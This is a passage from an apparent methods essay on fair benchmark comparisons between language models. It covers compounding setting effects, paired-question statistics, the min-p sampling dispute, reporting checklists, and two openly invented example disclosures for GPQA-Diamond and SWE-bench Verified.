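Estimating the effect of each setting from public scores would avoid the cost of rerunning models. Gringras and Salahshoor include such an estimate in *Frontier Lag*. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 25 trials at maximum thinking, and multiply it by a series of fractions. Each fraction represents the share of performance left when an evaluation falls short in one respect. The product of these fractions is about 0.12, which would reduce 80.8% to roughly 10%.

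Four of the fractions involve a change of model as well as the change named in the label:

| Label | Fraction left | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Tier (a developer's stronger or cheaper models) | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

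The reasoning step compares a newer model with an older one, so the 0.90 combines two effects:

`0.90 = fraction left by the change of model × fraction left by turning reasoning off`

If the older model with reasoning on would have kept 95% of the score, turning reasoning off lowered the score by about another 5%. If it would have kept only 85%, the second fraction is 1.06, so turning reasoning off must have raised the score. The published scores are consistent with both possibilities. The scaffold step, which has the largest effect of the four, has the same problem because 3.7 Sonnet was also a newer model than 3.5 Sonnet.

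The tier step has to change the model, because a tier is a choice between models. But Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet also belong to different generations, so the step combines differences in price level and generation.

These four fractions multiply to 0.29, so the remaining ones must multiply to about 0.41. Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated some of their values rather than taking them from a direct comparison. Errors compound quickly in a long product. Nine fractions of 0.95 leave 63% of the original score, while nine of 0.90 leave 39%.

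Multiplying the fractions also assumes that each setting has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. Astra's results on ARC Prize's two harnesses are a clear counterexample. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose the four model changes and call independence a simplification. Their figure of 0.12 illustrates how several omissions could compound, but quoting it as the effect of settings would be a mistake.

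A better test would use Opus 4.6 throughout and change one thing at a time. For example, it could compare reasoning on and off in the same scaffold, then compare two scaffolds at the same reasoning effort. The order of the changes could still matter, because turning reasoning off might lower the score more before the tools are removed than afterwards.

### Rerunning with paired questions

When a gap fails the check in step 3, the remaining option is to rerun both models at the same setting. Comparing the results question by question is much more informative than comparing two percentages, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better.

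Let b be the number of questions that only A answers correctly, and c the number that only B does. On n questions,

`gap = (b − c) / n`

`SE of the gap = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n`

Suppose model A answers 157 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly and model B answers 147, a gap of 5.1 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap has a standard error of 4.2 points and looks like noise. But if both models got the same 142 questions right, then only A was right on 15 and only B on 5. Comparing the models question by question lowers the standard error to 2.2 points. The gap is 2.3 times that, which is fairly good evidence that A is better at this setting.

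With several runs per model, an evaluator can average each model's results on each question before taking the differences between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for their significance tests, and used two kinds of test in case the differences were not normally distributed. They set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.01.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many questions a rerun needs. If the models disagree on a fraction d of the questions, meaning that exactly one of them is right, then detecting a gap g at about two standard errors takes

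`n = 4d / g²`

In the example above, d is about 0.10 and g about 0.05, so around 160 questions are enough. A 2-point gap with the same rate of disagreement would need 1,000 questions, five times as many as GPQA-Diamond has. Extra runs would reduce only the disagreement that comes from random draws. Estimating the required number of questions before a rerun can save an evaluator from paying for one that is too small to detect the gap.

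Pairing questions does not correct for mismatched settings, but some evaluators pair questions and also match settings. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models in 192 runs on choosing the intended meaning of a word, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river. They treat reasoning effort as a separate dimension and consider comparisons fair only between models at the same effort tier.

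In this case, with careful matching, the leading models showed little gap for the settings to explain. They scored close to 95%, with a best score of 95.6%, and paired tests could not distinguish the top three model families on either the full benchmark or a much smaller set of hard questions that experts had reviewed. Reasoning effort still mattered elsewhere on the leaderboard, where higher accuracy came with more reasoning and higher cost.

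At this level of accuracy, errors in the answer key can matter more than the settings. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review suspicious questions, who changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions that had no valid answer. Before the review, a model that chose the correct meaning on a mislabelled question lost a point. Such errors could reverse the ranking of two models a fraction of a point apart, and rerunning both at matched settings would not correct them.

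Prompts can matter about as much. Philippov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o's score on this kind of task varied by about 5 points between prompt templates. That is far more than the gaps between today's leading models, so a matched comparison should fix the prompt as well as the effort, or try several prompts on both models.

A rerun at one common setting gives only one row of the decomposition. Running each model at two settings, such as the ones the original reports used for A and for B, gives all four scores and shows whether the same model leads at both. If it does, the choice of common setting doesn't matter much to the reader. If the leader changes, as it did for DeepSeek and Qwen, an accurate report gives a separate ranking for each setting.

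## Running and reporting a comparison that others can check

An evaluator who reruns two models has to choose settings for each. There are four reasonable designs, and they measure different things, so two careful evaluators can reach opposite conclusions.

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Matched settings | Which model scores higher under one stated set of conditions? |
| Vendor recommendations | Which scores higher when people use it as its developer advises? |
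| Best settings after equal tuning | Which can reach the higher score with the same amount of tuning? |
| Score against tokens or cost | Which scores higher for a given amount of computation or money? |

Matched settings are easy to check, but the same value, such as a shared temperature, can suit one model better than the other. This matters less when readers will use the models under the same limit. A company that stops every task after ten minutes or $2 needs to know which model does better under that cap, even if the cap is much harder on one of them. This reasoning justifies matching time and money limits and, less exactly, token limits, but not effort labels.

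If each model is run at its vendor's recommended settings, a developer can win the comparison by advising customers to spend more on tokens. A model that needs max effort and 50,000 tokens per question may beat one that uses 5,000 without being better in any way that matters to customers. But customers who follow the advice will get that performance, and they can see what it costs if the evaluator also publishes the token counts.

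Tuning each model's settings keeps a bad setting from lowering its score, but equal tuning is hard to define. Ten trials cover a smaller share of the possible settings for a model that accepts a temperature, a top-p and an effort level than for one that accepts only an effort level. Picking the best score on the test questions also rewards luck. An evaluator can deal with most of these problems by giving each model the same number of trials, tuning on separate questions, and then running only the chosen settings on the test.

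Plotting score against cost is probably the most useful design for someone choosing a model, and also the most expensive, because each model needs several runs at several settings. Prices change, and one model's tokens may hold more text than another's. Publishing token counts and dated prices separately lets readers redo the calculation. The curves may cross, so that neither model is better overall, but it is still useful to report that A is better below $1 per task and B above it.

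### The dispute over min-p

Unequal tuning can create an advantage on its own, as a dispute over min-p shows. Min-p, the sampling rule mentioned earlier, removes tokens that are much less likely than the top one. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, gave the paper an oral presentation in 2025. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support the claim. The dispute was about sampling rules tested on the same models, but unequal tuning causes the same problem when comparing models.

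Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of design. These are some of the original accuracy results for Mistral 7B:

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

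Min-p leads top-p by almost 18 points on GSM8K when both run at temperature 1.5. When each rule runs at its best temperature in the table, top-p leads by 0.9 points, which is within the standard error. On GPQA, their best scores are practically tied. Min-p leads there by 24 points at temperature 3.0, but its score of 24.6% is about what random guessing would get on four-option questions.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that comparing at fixed temperatures makes sense because users commonly pick a specific temperature. That is a fair reason, and the table is good evidence that min-p helps someone who wants a high temperature, perhaps to get more varied stories. But the table is not evidence that min-p gives better answers than top-p when the user can choose any temperature.

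The tuning problem is clearest in the creative-writing test, where a language model judged each output against one from plain sampling at temperature 1.0. Schaeffer and colleagues found from the test's code that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling. Each win rate had a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points, or a standard error of about 1.9. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 settings of one rule, 10 of another and 2 of a third, and all the settings are equally good, with independent errors of this size. Through luck alone, the best result will exceed the true win rate on average by about 3.5 points for the first rule, 2.9 for the second and 1.1 for the third.

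Luck may well have contributed to the highest win rate that Nguyen and colleagues list, 56.5% for min-p at a temperature of 1.5. When they repeated that setting with another seed, the win rate was 52.9%, slightly below the 53.2% they report for plain sampling at the same temperature. A fairer comparison uses the five min-p settings and five top-p settings in their full list at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, which average 49.9% for min-p and 50.2% for top-p.

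A badly chosen baseline can have the same effect as too little tuning. In one part of a study with human readers, Nguyen and colleagues set top-p to 0.1, which keeps only the leading token whenever its probability is at least 10%. That is close to greedy decoding, so readers probably saw three very similar stories. At temperature 1, they rated the diversity of the top-p stories 2.4 out of 10 and the min-p stories 5.8. With top-p at 0.9 and a looser min-p setting, the ratings were 7.0 for top-p and 7.7 for min-p. A later version of the study dropped the 0.1 setting.

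Schaeffer and colleagues then ran their own comparison on GSM8K, with temperatures from 0 to 3 and six values each for top-p, top-k and min-p. They varied the number of settings tried per sampling rule from 1 to 100, so the result didn't depend on one arbitrary amount of tuning. For each number, they drew that many settings at random for each rule, took the best score, and repeated this 150 times. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, though min-p now scored higher on 2 of 12 models.

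This rerun covered only one benchmark and took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, more than most evaluators could afford. Schaeffer and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether all samplers perform alike after equal tuning. But they make a convincing case that, outside high temperatures, the original advantage could have come from the extra tuning.

### The order of the work

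A comparison between models can avoid most of these problems if the evaluator works in this order:

1. **Write down the settings before the run.** The plan should name the design, the model versions, the sampling values, the effort levels, the number of runs and the treatment of cut-off answers. A dated file in a public repository is enough. If the evaluator tries other settings along the way, the paper should list them. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a guide for social scientists, recommends summarising any significant exploration of other models, prompts and settings in the supplement.

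2. **Confirm that the API applied them.** For effort, the evaluator can compare reasoning tokens at low and high, as described earlier. For temperature, one rough test is to ask for a random city 20 times at 0 and 20 times at 1. If the answers vary equally, the setting may not be working. Response identifiers can show whether the service is returning stored copies.

3. **Pilot the output limit.** This needs questions from outside the test, and each model should run at the highest effort in the comparison. A small pilot can miss a problem: if none of 50 responses hits the limit, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. With 150 responses, that falls to 2%.

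4. **Repeat the runs.** If single-run scores have a standard deviation of s, each model needs about k = 2s² / SE² runs to bring the random part of the gap's standard error down to SE. With s at 2.5 points and a target of 1 point, that is 13 runs each. Alternating between the models over the same days keeps a change at one provider from affecting only the later runs.

5. **Log what each response used and why it stopped.** The log should separate input, reasoning and visible output tokens. For agents, Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask for counts of each kind of failure, such as refusals, loops, tool errors, timeouts and wrong final states. A paragraph about typical mistakes doesn't meet their standard.

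6. **Try a second setting.** The evaluator changes the effort or the budget for both models and checks whether the same one still leads.

### When money is short

The written plan, the API check and the logging cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to drop them. The pilot is also worth keeping because one bad output limit can ruin every later run. The repeats are the best place to save. For n questions with k attempts each, the variance of the gap is roughly

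`variance = (V_questions + V_draws / k) / n`

where V_questions is how much the true gap differs between questions and V_draws is the noise from random draws on one question. If the evaluator can afford B attempts per model, then n = B / k and the variance becomes (k × V_questions + V_draws) / B, which is smallest when k is 1. New questions are therefore a better use of money than repeated attempts until the benchmark runs out of questions. Repeating a few dozen questions still gives some idea of how unstable the answers are.

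Agent benchmarks can be too expensive to run in full even once. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, WebArena has 812 and OSWorld has 369, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the cost of running such sets at thousands of dollars per model. Using a subset is fine if the evaluator chooses it at random beforehand, publishes the list of tasks and reports the run as partial.

Evaluators can also run the second setting on a subset of questions, though this will reveal only large changes. If two models' results differ on 10% of questions, a gap measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

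### What the reporting schemas ask for

Five schemas cover at least some of these settings. One is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science whose item B.3 covers model settings. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reproduces this checklist and fills it in. Gringras and Salahshoor propose another checklist, VERSIO-AI, alongside their audit. Three of its 13 items form a core set: the exact model version, the level of capability that the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on.

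| Schema | Temperature | Output limit | Reasoning effort | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Has a field | Has a field | Has a field for reasoning | Not among the settings that Evaluation Cards reads |
| Evaluation Cards | Needed for a basic pass | Needed for a basic pass | Not needed for a basic pass | Not needed for a basic pass |
| VERSIO-AI v1.2 | Sampling is item 12, outside the core | Not in the core | Core asks only for on or off | Not in the core |
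| Five-field agent schema | Part of the sampling configuration | Token cap and stopping rule | Not listed | Input and output tokens |
| GUIDE-LLM, item B.3 | Listed | Listed | Level and any budget | Not in this item |

The schemas also differ in strictness. Reuel and colleagues describe Evaluation Cards as permissive, so a partly filled record still counts. Under GUIDE-LLM, researchers report settings "as applicable". *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) is more helpful because it separates requirements from recommendations and tags items that apply only to certain studies, such as those using agents. These tags are useful because leaving out the stopping rule is a serious omission for an agent but irrelevant for a single multiple-choice question.

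GUIDE-LLM best covers what the evaluator requested, but a paper could complete item B.3 without showing how much the model reasoned. This matters because models with the same budget can use very different numbers of tokens, as in the multiple-choice experiment described earlier. The five-field agent schema records the tokens, tool calls, time and money that a run used, but not the effort level. A reader could see that a model generated few tokens without knowing whether the evaluator had set the effort level to low. Evaluators can fill both gaps by combining item B.3 with the agent schema's cost field.

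Neither of those two parts covers how many settings the evaluator tried before the final run. GUIDE-LLM comes close, with an item on whether the researchers refined their prompts after seeing results. A similar item on temperature and effort would have been useful in the min-p dispute.

### Who uses the schemas

Researchers in behavioural and social science have started to use GUIDE-LLM. The affect study includes a completed checklist, as do *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), on explanations of charts, and *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), on training people to respond with empathy. None of the three is a benchmark comparison, but the same items apply.

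VERSIO-AI is at an earlier stage. Gringras and Salahshoor call it a candidate specification, opened it to 60 days of comments with their September 2026 paper, and expect the sampling item to change. They want journals to require the three core items at submission and funders to make disclosure a condition of grants. Reporting the core items would take about two sentences in a methods section. These requirements would improve on current practice, but the two sentences could still omit the effort level, the output limit and the temperature.

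Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of forms that evaluators must fill in by hand, because the forms duplicate work and researchers have not widely adopted them. Their system collects the information from existing records instead. This seems more realistic for temperature and token counts, which software can log automatically. The system can't recover settings that nobody recorded, or show why an evaluator chose a setting.

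### Writing down what the provider hides

A blank field could mean that the evaluator forgot to record a setting, left it at the default or had no way to find it. Evaluators should write "not exposed by the provider" only in the last case. The agent schema already handles random seeds this way, accepting either a seed or a statement that the provider exposes none.

| What happened | What to write |
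|---|---|
| The API rejects the setting | "Temperature: the API does not accept one; value in use not exposed by the provider." |
| The API accepts it but does not confirm it | "Temperature: 0.6 requested; the provider does not report the value applied." |
| The documentation says it has no effect | "Temperature: 0 requested; ignored, according to the provider's documentation." |
| The evaluator did not send it | "Effort: not sent; documented default on 2 October 2026 was medium." |

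The affect study's completed checklist is a good example to follow. In it, the researchers report that they sent no top-p, top-k, seed or effort setting, so the providers' defaults applied. They also note that numerical precision may have varied between hosts and that the service forwarding the requests did not report it.

### Two completed disclosures

Both examples use invented models and results. The first is for a reasoning benchmark:

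| Item | Model A, commercial API | Model B, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | GPQA-Diamond, all 198 questions | Same |
| Harness and prompt | Public repository at a named commit | Same |
| Version and dates | Dated model ID; 1–3 October 2026 | Weights at a named commit; same dates |
| Host and precision | Developer's API; precision not exposed by the provider | Own servers; 16-bit; named engine version |
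| Temperature and top-p | API accepts neither; values in use not exposed by the provider | 0.6 and 0.95, as the developer recommends |
| Seeds | Not exposed by the provider | 1 to 8 |
| Reasoning | High effort | Thinking on; no effort levels |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens, including reasoning | Same |
| Runs | 8, averaged | Same |
| Average tokens per response | 9,200 reasoning, 400 visible | 11,700 reasoning, 600 visible |
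| Cut-off responses, scored as wrong | 3 of 1,584 | 14 of 1,584 |
| Cost | $152 for output, at $10 per million tokens | 31 GPU-hours |
| Other settings tried | Medium effort, on 50 separate questions | None |
| Score | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Score at a second setting, 2 runs | 81.1% at medium effort | 78.0% with thinking capped at 8,000 tokens |

The text should then give the gap and its uncertainty, for example 3.5 points with a paired standard error of 1.9. Model A leads at both settings, but the evidence for that lead is fairly weak. Cut-off answers can't explain the lead, since they affected less than 1% of either model's responses.

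An agent benchmark needs more detail on the scaffold and the run budget:

| Item | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks, 3 attempts each | Same |
| Version and dates | Dated model ID; 1–5 October 2026 | Same |
| Scaffold and environment | Named commit; digest of the exact container image | Same |
| Temperature | 1.0 requested; provider does not report the value applied | API does not accept one; value in use not exposed by the provider |
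| Top-p and seed | Not sent; values in use not exposed by the provider | Same |
| Effort | High | Max |
| Reasoning kept between steps | Yes | Yes |
| Output limit per request | 32,000 tokens | Same |
| Run budget | Hard stop at 150 steps, 2 million tokens (input and output) or 60 minutes; no countdown shown to the model | Same |
| Average tokens per attempt | 610,000 input, 14,000 output | 940,000 input, 31,000 output |
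| Average cost per attempt | $1.36, at $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens | $1.10, at $1 and $5 |
| Attempts that submitted a patch | 1,431 | 1,302 |
| Attempts stopped by steps, tokens, time | 22, 41, 6 | 35, 148, 15 |
| Attempts graded | 1,500 of 1,500 | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| Score | 71.2% | 66.8% |
| Score on 100 random tasks, one attempt each | 71% at 2 million tokens, 72% at 4 million | 66% at 2 million tokens, 71% at 4 million |

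Model D hit the token cap in 9.9% of its attempts and Model C in 2.7%. If those attempts all scored zero, a larger budget could add up to 9.9 points to D's score, more than twice the 4.4-point gap. In the smaller test, the gap shrank from 5 points to 1 when the budget doubled, which also suggests that the cap lowers D's score more than C's, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. On this evidence, a company that caps each task at 2 million tokens should still prefer C, while one that allows 4 million has little reason to choose between them on accuracy.
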